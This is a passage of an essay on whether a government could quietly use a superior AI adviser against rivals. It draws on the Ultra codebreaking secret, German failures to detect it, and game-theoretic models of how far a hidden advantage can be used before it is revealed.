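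Even leaders who use intelligence eagerly may not get what they want. British codebreakers read the major American and Japanese diplomatic codes before and during a naval conference in Geneva in 1927. The conference still collapsed, because Britain wanted more cruisers than any American government would pay to match.

At the London naval talks in 1930, the British read the telegrams of every foreign delegation, but MacDonald had already made the most important concessions to the Americans before the talks began. When the decoded messages revealed that the navy's leaders in Tokyo were resisting an agreement, Britain and the United States put pressure on the Japanese government. The pressure mainly irritated the Japanese officials who were trying to help the two countries. Ferris judges that Britain had excellent intelligence but mediocre policy, and that the outcome was disastrous.

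The American success of 1921 also faded. Britain and Japan built up to their limits and added cruisers, which the treaty did not restrict in number. Congress would not spend as much, and by Ferris's estimate the real balance slipped almost to 5:4:3. Someone comparing the three navies at the end of the decade would not have guessed that the United States had been reading Japan's instructions.

Chance further weakens the connection between better advice and better outcomes. Suppose a new AI system raises the share of correct recommendations from 60 to 75 per cent, and the leader follows its advice half the time. A correct choice succeeds 70 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 40 per cent. The chance of success rises from 58 to 62.5 per cent when the leader follows the advice, and doesn't change when the leader ignores it. Overall, the success rate rises by only 2.25 percentage points,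 even though the share of correct recommendations rose by 15.

### Must an advantage that nobody sees be small?

The same calculation supports an objection to the idea of a powerful but invisible advantage. If much better analysis improves results by only two points, the advantage may go unnoticed because it is small. A rival that can find no effect on its ships, contracts or borders may have lost very little.

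The objection rests on confusing a hidden cause with a hidden effect. A large effect can be plainly visible while people argue about its cause. Everyone at the Washington conference could see the 10:6 ratio, and every Japanese admiral knew what it meant, but they could not tell whether codebreaking had helped to bring it about.

Small effects can also add up. If a government makes 400 comparable decisions a year, a gain of 2.25 percentage points means nine extra successes. If AI improves a country's terms by 1 per cent on 200 contracts worth 500 million dollars each, the country gains a billion dollars, but the gain on each contract is only five million, which a few hours of hard bargaining could explain. The gain is harder to detect when the loss is spread across many countries. Forty countries sharing it equally would lose 25 million each, whereas a single country that signed all 200 contracts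 would lose the full billion, and its finance ministry may well notice.

Some of the largest benefits may be disasters that never happen. A better AI system would not have raised the false alarm about the Chinese ship in spring 2026. The ship would have continued its voyage, and neither Beijing nor Washington would have known what they had avoided. Avoiding one unnecessary war in twenty years could be worth more to a country than slightly better trade deals throughout that period.

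But the system's owner cannot observe the avoided disaster either, so the argument is easy to abuse. An intelligence service could claim to have prevented any number of wars and use that claim to justify any budget. Avoiding a disaster can be a large benefit even if nobody can see it, but that is not evidence that a particular system has prevented one.

A few decisions also matter far more than the rest. If success in a crisis is worth a trillion dollars to a country, raising the chance of success by 2.25 percentage points is worth $22.5 billion on average. A rival sees one crisis with one outcome and can learn very little from it. But leaders may be most inclined to trust their instincts on these same decisions, as the Iran war suggests. A leader who follows the AI's advice on trade quotas but ignores it on war gains nothing from it in the crisis.

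The objection is strongest against a decisive advantage, one that lets a state win nearly every dispute with the same rival while the rival suspects nothing. Germany's failure to detect Ultra shows that a country can suffer heavy losses without finding the cause, but it would still know that it was losing. A government that kept doing worse than its rival in negotiations could replace its negotiators, change its ciphers, bring in allies or refuse to bargain. Some of these steps would reduce the rival's gains even if nobody guessed that an AI had produced them.

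## How was the Ultra secret kept, and why did Germany not find it out?

The Allies kept Ultra secret by letting few commanders see the decrypts and by giving the Germans another explanation for the successes the decrypts made possible. German officers still noticed something was wrong and investigated repeatedly, but they blamed traitors, captured documents and radar. Although they made their ciphers harder to break, they never made the simple changes that would have shut the Allies out.

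### From a decrypt to an attack

On 24 May 1943, U-boat headquarters ordered 16 submarines to a numbered square on the German navy's chart of the Atlantic. Bletchley Park broke the message promptly, HistoryNet reports, and sent it to the navies' submarine-tracking rooms in London and Washington. Allied aircraft could then have flown straight to the square, but if they had done so every time, the Germans would soon have guessed where the information came from.

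The British first hid the source by giving early reports the code name Boniface, after a fictional agent with a network throughout Germany. Deutsch explains in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret* that Churchill used the name so that German intelligence, if it came across the reports, would assume he was relying on a super agent. After a leak, the Germans would then have looked for a person and left their cipher machines alone.

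Special Liaison Units, small teams attached to major headquarters, controlled who saw Ultra material. An officer handed the commander a summary, stayed while he read it, then took it back and destroyed it. There were about 40 of these units by the end of the war. One-time pads protected Ultra messages in transit.

More than ten thousand people at Bletchley Park had some share in the secret, so Bletchley could not protect it by limiting how many people knew. It told them plainly what was at stake. According to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (Times Higher Education, 2007), a review of R. A. Ratcliff's history of the subject, knowing the truth made people realise how much damage a lapse could do.

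Commanders could act on a decrypt only if another source could plausibly explain the action. Churchill himself checked that they followed this rule. When a British naval signal from Malta gave details of an enemy convoy that Ultra had also revealed, he asked Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, whether someone had been careless. Menzies replied that the signal was based on an aircraft's sighting, which "quite naturally corresponded" with the decrypts (International Churchill Society, 2013).

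When no other source could explain what the Allies knew, they created one. In the Mediterranean they sent aircraft and submarines to "find" supply ships whose routes they already knew, and the Germans and Italians saw the searchers or heard their radios. The Allies sent two or three more patrols to other areas so that their own crews would not wonder why a single patrol always found the enemy. Axis officers concluded that the Allies had some 400 submarines in the Mediterranean and a huge reconnaissance fleet on Malta, when they actually had 25 submarines and, at times, three aircraft.

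### Yamamoto, and other cases with thin cover

Sometimes there was no time for a search before attacking. When five ships left Naples for North Africa with essential supplies at a critical moment in the fighting, Churchill had to decide whether to attack on the decrypts alone. The Allies sank all five, and the Germans suspected a leak. The Allies then sent a radio message congratulating an invented spy in Naples. Some accounts say the Germans decrypted the message and believed it.

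The Americans took a similar risk in the Pacific. On 14 April 1943 their listening stations picked up a message in JN-25D, a version of the Japanese navy's main code. According to Cox (2018) in *Operation Vengeance*, the message was harder to read because Japan had recently changed the system after losing a submarine in shallow water. It gave the route and times of a tour by Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the Japanese fleet.

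Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, knew that ambushing Yamamoto might lead Japan to change the code. According to HistoryNet, he decided the risk was worth taking because Japan had nobody of comparable stature to replace Yamamoto. He and his intelligence officer prepared a cover story that Australian coastwatchers, lookouts hidden in the jungle around Rabaul, had tipped off the Americans. Nimitz also suggested making the attack "appear fortuitous". Eighteen American fighters took off from Guadalcanal on 18 April, shot down Yamamoto's aircraft and killed him.

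This cover was weaker than the Mediterranean patrols because a lookout could report that aircraft had left Rabaul but would have had trouble knowing their destination or arrival time. The gamble succeeded, since the Americans went on reading Japanese naval messages, but one success does not show that the odds were good. Nimitz was weighing the value of using a secret now against its value later, which is also the tradeoff in formal models of the problem.

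### Why historians reject the Coventry story

The best-known story about what Britain sacrificed to protect Ultra is false. F. W. Winterbotham, who had organised the liaison units, claimed in his 1974 book *The Ultra Secret* that Churchill knew in advance about the German raid on Coventry on 14 November 1940 and let it happen to avoid exposing the source.

Ultra had revealed that a large raid was coming and indicated three possible targets, including London and Coventry. The British identified Coventry only late that afternoon, when they detected the radio beams that would guide the bombers. Their countermeasures failed. Churchill was on his way to the country when he heard that London might be the target, and he turned back to watch the raid from a roof in Whitehall. He would hardly have done so if he had known the bombers were going to Coventry.

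R. V. Jones, the government scientist who had worked on the beams, and Peter Calvocoressi, who had served at Bletchley Park, were among those who refuted the claim. The British also had no need to sacrifice Coventry to protect Ultra, because the beams would have explained any defence of the city. Winterbotham wrote from memory, and Deutsch thought he sometimes let his imagination roam.

Secrecy had other harmful effects. In August 1941, decrypts alerted the British to massacres in the occupied Soviet Union, including massacres of Jews, and the government withheld the details to protect the source. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, was not allowed to see Ultra. He therefore did not know that senior commanders had high-level German evidence of how much the bombing of oil plants was hurting Germany, and he dismissed orders to attack the plants as a distraction.

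### What the German investigators found

The Germans had strong evidence that Enigma had been broken almost from the start of the war. Meyer, in *Der Fall WICHER*, an internal history for the US National Security Agency, writes that in 1939 they captured Polish files containing decrypted German messages. Polish prisoners confirmed that their service had read Enigma. But the officers who talked were too senior to know the method, and the young mathematicians who knew it had escaped or were never questioned. An army officer who held the captured files never showed them to his counterpart at the high command because the two were on bad terms.

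German experts then examined the machine and found a weakness. Operators enciphered the setting for each message twice, and in some cases this gave the key away. The experts thought exploiting this would take a special machine or a very long job with punched cards, and they doubted that Poland had managed either. In fact, the Poles had built such a machine. The Germans changed the procedure in 1940, increased the number of letter pairs that the machine swapped from six to ten, and stopped investigating.

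At sea, the Germans grew suspicious when the British seemed too lucky in finding their vessels. After the battleship *Bismarck* sank in May 1941, they blamed loose talk and secret agents. Historians disagree about how the British found the ship. Times Higher Education says Ultra helped, while Deutsch credits direction-finding, which locates a transmitter from bearings on its signal. On another occasion, three U-boats met at a tiny island, and a British warship promptly appeared. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, asked for a review, which concluded that Enigma was not the source of any leak. *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) reports that the navy's evaluation that month found no problems.

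Better evidence came from the Allies' own messages, because the German navy was reading some British ciphers. In March 1943 its codebreakers decrypted an Allied report that gave the position of a group of U-boats and attributed it to direction-finding. Those U-boats had sent no signals, so direction-finding could not have located them. Unusually, the Germans could check this cover story and find it false. Stout (2003), in *Action This Day*, takes this case from research by the historian Ralph Erskine.

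It happened again in late April, when a decrypted Allied report placed five U-boats in an area where none had used its radio for several days. Dönitz called this "disquieting" in his log, according to Weapons and Warfare. He soon replaced his head of communications, partly for other reasons, but the successor was just as sure that Enigma was unbreakable.

In August 1943 the German navy noticed that Allied forces had turned up at every one of its rendezvous over a period of days, which was a marked change from before. If ordinary patrols would have found one meeting in five, they would find six in a row by luck about once in 16,000 times. But a traitor, a stolen list of settings or a broken cipher would each have led to the same six discoveries. Sending an order for a false rendezvous only by Enigma might at least have shown whether the leak lay in the cipher.

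That same month, German military intelligence passed on a warning that the Allies were reading the orders to U-boats. The warning came through Switzerland, apparently from someone in the US Navy Department. The German navy replied that continuous reading was out of the question, though the enemy might have recovered cipher papers from a sunken U-boat. It ordered captains to alter their cipher settings with a secret keyword. This would have stopped an enemy who had only the captured papers, but codebreakers could still work out the settings from the messages.

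In March 1944, the sinking of a submarine and the tanker *Brake* at a meeting in the Indian Ocean caused another crisis. The navy gave each U-boat its own Enigma settings and had a young lieutenant named Frowein study the machine's security. Within a few months he showed that an enemy who could guess 50 letters of a message could break the key. The navy decorated him and ordered new rotors, but it was too late for them to make a difference.

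### Why the wrong explanations won

Ratcliff's *Search for Security* studied the German navy's surviving investigations and found that the investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously. They blamed Allied agents and, above all, radar and other devices for locating submarines.

The Germans were confident partly because Enigma had so many possible settings. By Deutsch's figure, the version with five rotors to choose from had six sextillion, a 6 followed by 21 zeros. A machine that tried a billion settings a second would need about 190,000 years to try them all. The Allied codebreakers avoided this search by guessing a phrase that a message probably contained and using machines to eliminate settings that could not have produced it. German specialists knew that such attacks were possible but thought they would take too much effort to be practical.

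Radar was a persuasive explanation for the U-boat losses because it was partly true. A new short-wave radar that could pick out a submarine's conning tower came into use in spring 1943, just as losses rose. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the American navy's codebreaking unit, OP-20-G, describes a constant flow of messages to U-boats about Allied location devices. In August 1943, the month of the warning about Enigma, the German navy set up a section to study those devices. A former U-boat commander who wrote a history for the British Admiralty after the war still gave radar as the main reason for the defeat.

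The organisation of the German forces also kept the evidence from being brought together. A directive from Hitler in 1940 restricted information to those who needed it. The navy apparently never heard about the captured Polish files, and the armed forces' high command did not hear about the warning from Washington. In March 1944 a technical commission established that Poland had broken Enigma before the war, but its report did not reach the naval office reviewing the cipher. Stout doubts that the report would have made a difference, since that office's task was to explain why the enemy could not have read German signals.

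Meyer argues that by 1944 the Germans acted as if they knew the Allies were reading Enigma, contrary to the usual view that they suspected little. They forbade its use for secret information, moved traffic to cables and spread the rest over many separate keys. Senior officials said after the war that they had thought the machine unbreakable, but captured diaries show much less confidence. Meyer and Ratcliff can both be right, because the Germans could have worried about Enigma without understanding what was wrong with it. They feared that someone was betraying or stealing the keys. They also moved some of their most sensitive messages to a cipher teleprinter that they trusted completely but that Bletchley Park was also reading.

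Meyer also argues that a secret's survival does not show that the rules protecting it were sound, though people assume this about Ultra. The Germans obtained the central fact several times, from Polish files, from prisoners and from an informant, yet Ultra survived. A few more interrogations in 1939, or one officer willing to share a file, might have ended it. The rules kept German suspicions vague, but luck and German mistakes probably did at least as much to protect the secret.

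The British were no better at detecting that the enemy was reading their messages. Deutsch writes that the Royal Navy ignored mounting signs year after year, despite its convoy losses. It accepted the truth only in 1943, after Bletchley Park decrypted a message in which U-boat headquarters sent its submarines information that plainly came from British dispatches. Dermot Turing finds in his 2024 book on the subject, as described in StrategyPage's *Book Review*, that both sides spent far more on breaking the enemy's ciphers than on protecting their own.

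### Three decades of histories without Ultra

Historians knew how the battles had ended, and they had German records that the wartime Allies lacked. Deutsch, who had served in American wartime intelligence, was astonished by how little historians had speculated about Allied codebreaking before Winterbotham's book came out in 1974.

Some of the results might have made Germany suspicious. During two months in the summer of 1941, when the British could read the German navy's messages, the Germans attacked only one of about fifty North Atlantic convoys. The Allies achieved tactical surprise in all their more important offensives except the landing at Salerno, whereas Deutsch could find only one clear case of Allied surprise in the First World War.

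The public also knew what codebreaking could do. *Yamamoto's End*, a September 1945 newspaper report from the N.Z. Press Association, reported that the Americans had ambushed the admiral after solving a Japanese code. A few writers, mostly French or German, claimed that Enigma had been broken too, but they mixed the claim with doubtful stories and got little attention. In 1967 David Kahn's history *The Codebreakers* mentioned that the Allies had read U-boat messages with machinery that filled two buildings. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, revealed much of the early story in 1973, but he wrote in French, and few people in Britain or America noticed.

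Historians had few documents that could have corrected them. The liaison officers had destroyed their reports, so the files of armies and army groups contained no trace of Ultra. In May 1945 Churchill asked those who had received it to stay silent. The governments did not want the defeated countries to use codebreaking as an excuse, or the Soviet Union to improve its ciphers. The files did contain the aircraft sightings, agents' reports and direction-finding fixes that served as cover for Ultra. Deutsch admits that historians often repeated the cover story as fact. Many of these sources also made a real contribution, which makes Ultra's share even harder to work out.

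He expected the revelations to change the "why" of history more than the "what". Even after 1974, historians who knew about Ultra disagreed about how much it had affected the war. Kahn believed that the Allies would have won even if they had had the worst intelligence and the Germans the best. Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British intelligence, thought that Ultra had shortened the war by two to four years. Jeffrey Richelson suggested that it might have shortened the war by only three months, because the United States could have used an atomic bomb on Germany if the fighting had continued.

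The historians' silence about Ultra is good evidence that people can study outcomes closely for decades and miss a hidden cause, but weaker evidence that a rival would miss one. Most historians were not looking for a secret advantage. The Germans were losing submarines, so they had a strong motive to look, and they knew things that historians would have struggled to reconstruct, such as which U-boats had kept radio silence. They did become suspicious, partly because of results, but they could not tell from results whether the cause was a spy, a device or a broken cipher.

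### What carries over to AI analysis

A government with a covert lead in AI could hide it in much the same way. It could credit the AI's findings to a gifted analyst, as Britain credited Ultra to the invented spy Boniface, and it would often need less cover. A decrypt might give a ship's exact position in an empty ocean, and Britain then needed another explanation for an aircraft arriving there. If an AI system judged that enemy ships were most likely to use three particular sea lanes, the government would patrol all three more heavily, which would look like ordinary planning. But if AI predictions became as exact as Ultra decrypts, acting on them would create the same suspicious coincidences.

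A rival that blamed a spy might hold to that explanation as firmly as the Germans held to theirs, which was radar. This would be most likely if its investigators were defending their own work.

The main difference between Ultra and AI analysis is that Ultra depended on particular ciphers. On 1 February 1942 the German navy introduced a new version of Enigma for U-boats at sea, and the Allies could not read their messages until December. The Germans caused this blackout without knowing that the Allies had been reading the messages. Better reasoning from scattered records, such as the hospital tenders in the earlier example, does not depend on any one thing that a rival could change to stop it.

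The Ardennes offensive of December 1944 shows what an AI system might add. Hitler imposed radio silence, and Ultra gave no preliminary warning. The Allies overlooked other signs, which Deutsch considers quite adequate, because they had come to rely on the decrypts. An AI system that weighed all the evidence might have caught those signs. But commanders who were used to the system being right could make the same mistake, by assuming they were safe whenever it gave no warning.

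An AI advantage can still end, even though it doesn't depend on a single cipher that a rival could change. If the rival's own models catch up, the lead disappears, whether or not the rival ever knew it existed. Germany could not have ended Ultra by catching up in this way, because even reading every Allied message would not have made Enigma any safer.

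## How much of a hidden advantage can be used before it shows?

A government gains from a secret only by acting on it, and acting on it risks giving it away. Britain's rules for using Ultra were a practical answer to this problem. Game theorists have worked out exact answers for simpler cases. Some of their models deal with how much of its knowledge a player should act on when an opponent watches every move. Others deal with how important an occasion must be before the owner of a secret source or weapon should use it.

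### When every move is a clue

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began the study of such games in the 1960s. Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* describes the standard version. Chance picks one of two states, a or b, with equal probability, and only the informed player learns which. In every round, both players choose a move at the same time, then see each other's moves but not the payoff. Whatever the informed player gains, the rival loses. The state never changes, and both players care about their average result over many rounds. Renault notes that such a game can represent a conflict in which one side may understand the other's communications.

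For example, suppose cargo lies on one of two islands, and only the informed player knows which. Each night this player sends a boat to one island, and the rival, which has a single patrol ship, guards one. The boat brings back one unit of cargo if it goes to the island with the cargo and the rival guards the other. The rival sees where the boat goes but not whether it returns loaded.

If the boat goes to the right island every night, it has a one-in-two chance of success on the first night. After that, the rival knows which island to guard and the boat brings back nothing, so the long-run average is 0. If the informed player ignores the secret and tosses a coin each night, the boat goes to the right island half the time and avoids the patrol half the time, for an average of 1/4. In the long run, no strategy does better than ignoring the secret in this way.

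The islands game is one of three that Renault uses to show how much the answer can vary. The table gives the informed player's payoff for each of the rival's possible moves, from left to right.

| Game | Informed player's move | Payoffs in state a | Payoffs in state b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use is best | Top | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| | Bottom | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| No use is best (the islands) | Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
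| | Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Partial use is best | Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| | Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

In the full-use game, the informed player should always play Top in state a and Bottom in state b. This earns 0 every round, the best possible result, whereas ignoring the secret would lose 1/4 per round. The rival learns the state after one round but cannot use this knowledge.

In the partial-use game, playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b would earn an average of 2 in the first round, whatever the rival did. But it would reveal the state, and the rival could then keep the payoff at 0 by playing its middle move in state a and its left move in state b. Ignoring the secret also earns nothing, because the rival can play its right-hand move, which then gives an average payoff of 0.

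The informed player does best by revealing only part of what it knows. It picks a row at the start and plays it in every round. In state a, it picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and in state b it reverses these probabilities. A rival who sees Top learns only that state a is now 75 per cent likely. At that belief, the rival's three moves lose it 3, 1 and 1 per round on average, so it loses at least 1 whichever it chooses. The same is true if it sees Bottom. The informed player earns 1 per round only because it sometimes acts as though the other state were true.

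### The concavification theorem

Aumann and Maschler found a rule that covers all such games. Let p be the probability that the rival gives to state a, and let u(p) be the average payoff that the informed player can guarantee at that belief while ignoring the secret. A hint replaces p with one of several new beliefs, pₛ, each with some probability λₛ. The informed player can choose these beliefs, but they must average out to the original one, because a rival who understands the hints cannot expect to be misled by them. The best average payoff from such a hint is

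(cav u)(p) = max Σ λₛ u(pₛ), where Σ λₛ pₛ = p.

The theorem is that the value of a very long game equals (cav u)(p), where "cav" is short for concavification. If you stretch a string tightly over the graph of u, its height at p is (cav u)(p). The informed player should reveal nothing where the string lies on the graph, but a hint helps where the string passes above a dip.

In the islands game, the graph of u(p) = p(1 − p) is a single hump. The string follows the graph everywhere, so the value at p = 1/2 is 1/4. In the full-use game, the graph of u(p) = −p(1 − p) is a valley, and the string runs straight across the top at 0, which means revealing everything. In the partial-use game, the graph has two peaks of height 1, at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, with a dip to 0 between them. The string joins the peaks, and the best hint moves the rival's belief to either 1/4 or 3/4.

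A player can beat the long-run value for a while, as the boat does on its first night. But any such extra gain requires moves that depend on the secret, and those moves change the rival's belief. The belief can change only so much in total. (The squares of its changes add up, on average, to at most p(1 − p).) Once it has nearly stopped moving, the informed player has in effect stopped using the secret. Renault gives a limit on the value v_T of a game with T rounds:

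v_T(p) ≤ (cav u)(p) + M Σ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) / √T.

Here M is the largest payoff in the game, ignoring signs, and the sum runs over the states, where pₖ is the starting probability of state k. For the islands, the extra term is 1/√T. Over 100 nights, coin-tossing brings in 25 units on average, and using the secret can add at most 10. Over 10,000 nights, coin-tossing brings in 2,500 units on average, and using the secret can add at most 100.

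*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends part of the result to other goals that depend only on long-run behaviour. The informed player can still guarantee the best outcome for itself by revealing information once, at the start, and never using the secret again.

This is discouraging for someone who holds a single permanent secret. But intelligence seldom consists of one fact that stays true forever, and the conclusion is different when the secret facts change over time.

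### When the secret keeps changing

In *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information on one side*, Renault lets the state change between rounds. The changes follow a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The informed player sees each new state, but what the rival has learned goes out of date as the state changes.

Suppose a new cargo arrives each night on an island chosen by coin toss. The boat's trip tonight then doesn't help the rival tomorrow. Bressaud and Quas (2014) explain in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* that the boat can therefore go to the right island every night and succeed half the time, twice as often as when the cargo never moves.

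In between, the informed player has to weigh tonight's gain against tomorrow's. Let r be the probability that the next cargo arrives on the same island as the last. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues proved in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information* (2005) that the informed player's long-run average gain is r/(4r − 1) when r is between 1/2 and 2/3. The average is 0.4 at r = 2/3, about 0.348 when r is about 0.759, and 0.25 at r = 1, when the cargo always arrives on the same island.

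The best strategy at r = 2/3 is an example of restraint. Suppose the rival thinks the cargo is twice as likely to be on the north island as on the south.

- If the cargo is in the south, the boat goes there.
- If the cargo is in the north, the boat goes north only half the time and otherwise makes a useless trip south.

Whichever island the rival guards, the boat succeeds with probability 1/3. After a trip north, the rival knows where the cargo was, so the next night it again has a 2-to-1 belief. After a trip south, it has no idea where the cargo was, so the next night the boat can safely go to the right island, where it succeeds half the time. Over a long game, the rival has a 2-to-1 belief on three nights in five and an even one on the other two. The boat's average success rate is therefore 0.4, counting the trips it wastes to keep the rival uncertain.

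The informed player can do all its revealing in one round if the state is fixed, but if the state changes, the best strategy usually reveals information repeatedly, as *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) notes. Shaiderman (2025) showed in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* that a more patient informed player never gets a higher average payoff than a less patient one if the state's starting probabilities match its long-run probabilities.

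Even this tiny game lacks a complete solution. Bressaud and Quas proved that a strategy of this kind stays optimal until r reaches about 0.719 and that it is not optimal at about 0.733. Nobody can calculate the ideal amount of restraint for real diplomacy this way. The general result is more useful than the numbers, because it shows that the sooner a piece of knowledge expires, the more freely its owner can act on it. Knowing a rival's lowest acceptable price this week is more like knowing the location of a cargo that moves every night than of one that never moves.

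### Waiting for an occasion that is worth the risk

The stakes in the island games are the same every night, but real stakes vary, so the owner of a secret also has to decide which occasion to save it for. Axelrod's *The rational timing of surprise* (1979) treats cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons as examples of this problem. Axelrod and Iliev's *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014) adapts the 1979 model to attacks on computers.

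In their model, the owner learns each year how high the stakes are and uses the resource if they reach a chosen threshold. The chance that the resource stays usable is S (stealth) if the owner uses it and P (persistence) if not. The discount factor, w, is the value today of a unit of gain next year. The stakes reach the threshold with probability q, and G is the average gain when they do.

If the owner uses the resource, it gets G now, plus a chance S of still having a resource worth V next year. This comes to G + wSV. If it waits, it gets wPV. The value of the resource is therefore

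V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV,

and solving for V gives

V = qG / ((1 − wP) + qw(P − S)).

Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes, from 1 to 6, with a discount factor w of 0.9 and persistence P of 0.8. If the owner acts only on a 3 or higher, the chance of acting, q, is 2/3 and the average stakes when acting, G, are 4.5. With stealth S at 0.1, the value V is 3 divided by 0.70, or 4.29. Axelrod and Iliev calculated the value for every threshold and a range of stealth levels.

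| Stealth (S) | Best threshold | Share of years in which the owner acts | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 in 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 in 6 | 6.60 |
| 0.7 | 1 | every year | 9.46 |
| 0.8 | 1 | every year | 12.50 |

The formula implies that the owner should act whenever today's stakes exceed w(P − S)V, the future value that acting puts at risk. When S is 0.1, that value is 2.7, so a roll of 3 is enough to justify acting. When S is 0.8, the resource is as likely to survive if used as if left idle, so acting puts nothing at risk and the owner should act every time.

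Waiting makes more sense when the highest stakes are rare but enormous. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold at the lowest stealth level in the table is 16, so the owner acts in only one year out of three. At the highest level, the owner still acts every year, since waiting longer makes sense only if acting endangers the resource.

Persistence raises the best threshold for using a resource, whereas stealth lowers it. An owner who is likely to lose an advantage anyway has little reason to save it. With the ordinary die, if using a resource halves its chance of survival, the best threshold is 4 for a resource that would otherwise last indefinitely, and 1 for one that would otherwise have only a 30 per cent chance of lasting the year.

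Axelrod and Iliev use persistence and stealth to explain the timing of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant and escaped detection for 17 months. Its persistence was low because it depended on four software flaws that the vendors didn't know about but might have found at any time. Its stealth was good, and its creators seem to have used it as soon as they could.

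Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is from September 2010, when China halted exports of rare-earth materials after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. China controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But the pressure was obvious, and Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved this power for a more important dispute. The damage to China's position was probably smaller than they expected, since China used rare earths as leverage again in 2025.

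### Should a government use a hidden AI all the time?

Under these models, the case for constant use looks strong. Good advice leads to ordinary-looking decisions, so its stealth should be high. Known leads in AI last for months, so persistence over a year is probably low. Both point to a low threshold for use, so a government with a covert lead would consult its AI on minor questions, such as fishing quotas, as well as on wars.

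Regular use also has a practical benefit that the formula leaves out. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly when its owner needs it, because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. The same should hold for an AI adviser. A foreign ministry that had followed the adviser's recommendations in 200 minor disputes would know more about the adviser's mistakes than one that first used it in a nuclear crisis.

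The argument depends on a value for stealth, which nobody has measured for AI advice. Axelrod and Iliev could cite figures for computer attacks. Attacks that exploited an unknown flaw lasted 312 days on average, and outsiders independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws in two popular web browsers over three years. The owner of an AI advantage would have to guess, and might overestimate its stealth, as both sides in the Second World War overestimated the security of their own ciphers.

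In the basic model, a wrong guess does little harm. An owner who acts every year believing S is 0.8 when it is really 0.1 gets 3.85 instead of the best possible 4.29. But the model assumes that the owner loses only the resource when it is discovered. Paulson and Griffin criticise this assumption in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, and warn that the model may encourage governments to use cyber-weapons "early and often". Their example is the alleged American bugging of the German chancellor's phone, which damaged relations between the two countries when it came out.

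Adding such a loss to the formula makes overconfidence much more harmful. Suppose the owner loses 5 units if discovered, and discovery accounts for the whole difference between P and S. At a stealth of 0.1, each use carries an expected loss of 3.5, which is also the average roll of the die, so an owner who acts every year gains nothing on average. The best threshold rises from 3 to 5, and the resource is worth only about 1.4. At a stealth of 0.7, the best threshold rises only from 1 to 2. It still makes sense to use a stealthy adviser often, but not in trivial cases, where even a small risk of a scandal outweighs the gain.

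Paulson and Griffin also object that "stakes" are hard to define, since in a polarised political system every situation seems to have high stakes. A rule to use an AI system only when the stakes are high may likewise restrain nobody if each minister thinks their own negotiation qualifies.

#### Rivals who suspect nothing

The rival in Aumann and Maschler's model knows that a secret exists and what the possibilities are. In the islands game, it knows that there are two islands and that one has the cargo. It does not have to know the informed player's strategy because, as Castellon Koltun and colleagues explain, it can defend itself by adjusting to the payoffs that each possible state would have produced.

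A government may not have considered that a rival could have a hidden AI. If it gives that explanation no chance at all, no amount of evidence will persuade it. Against such an opponent, the boat could go to the right island every night without revealing the advantage. The same is true of an opponent who has settled on a wrong explanation, as the German navy did with radar.

By late 2026, however, no serious government can rule out that a rival has secret AI. The protection is also fragile because the evidence remains. A leak, or a spy like those who told Moscow about Venona, could prompt the other government to re-examine ten years of its own records, where moves that had seemed harmless would all become clues at once.

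#### Evidence that builds up

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the tenth use of a resource is no riskier than the first. That may suit a software flaw, which the victim either finds or doesn't. But a rival looking for a pattern of good decisions needs many cases to find one, so the first few uses carry almost no risk and later ones carry more. Paulson and Griffin's model is closer to this, because the chance of remaining undetected keeps falling for as long as a weapon is in use.

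The need for secrecy then limits how many times the owner can use the AI, rather than attaching a separate penalty to each use. Suppose that a rival ignores four strange setbacks a year but investigates after a fifth, and that the AI's owner gets one opportunity a month, with stakes from 1 to 6. The owner does better to act on about four opportunities, those with stakes of 5 or 6, than on all twelve, even though any single use seems harmless on its own. If the rival's officials forget, retire or change jobs, the number of safe uses gradually recovers, much as the rival's belief in the islands game goes out of date when the cargo moves.

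The owner can also use more of the advantage before it shows by choosing uses that cause no noticeable setback for the rival. For example, if the owner learns that a hostile general is bluffing and so decides not to mobilise, the general suffers no loss that he can measure.

#### Skill is more than one secret fact

The secret in the islands example is a single word, north or south, and one honest trip reveals it. But an AI adviser produces a new estimate for every question. When a government refuses a concession because its AI thinks the other side will give in, the other side may learn that the government guessed its limit, but it learns nothing about the AI's estimate for the next negotiation.

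Renault gives an example with three states and both kinds of secret. If the game starts in a or b, it moves between those two forever, and if it starts in c, it stays there. Whether the state is a or b today is short-term information, which the informed player can use and let expire. Whether the game is in c is long-term information, so once the rival learns it, that knowledge never goes out of date.

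A government with a covert lead needs to keep each estimate secret only for a short time, but the AI's existence secret for the long term. It can use the estimates freely, provided that together they do not reveal the AI. Even if they do, the rival gains less than the patrol ship's crew does from learning which island to guard, because knowing that the government has an excellent adviser does not reveal what the adviser will recommend. The rival can become more guarded, plant false clues, buy or build better AI, or refuse to bargain, but each of these takes time or has drawbacks.

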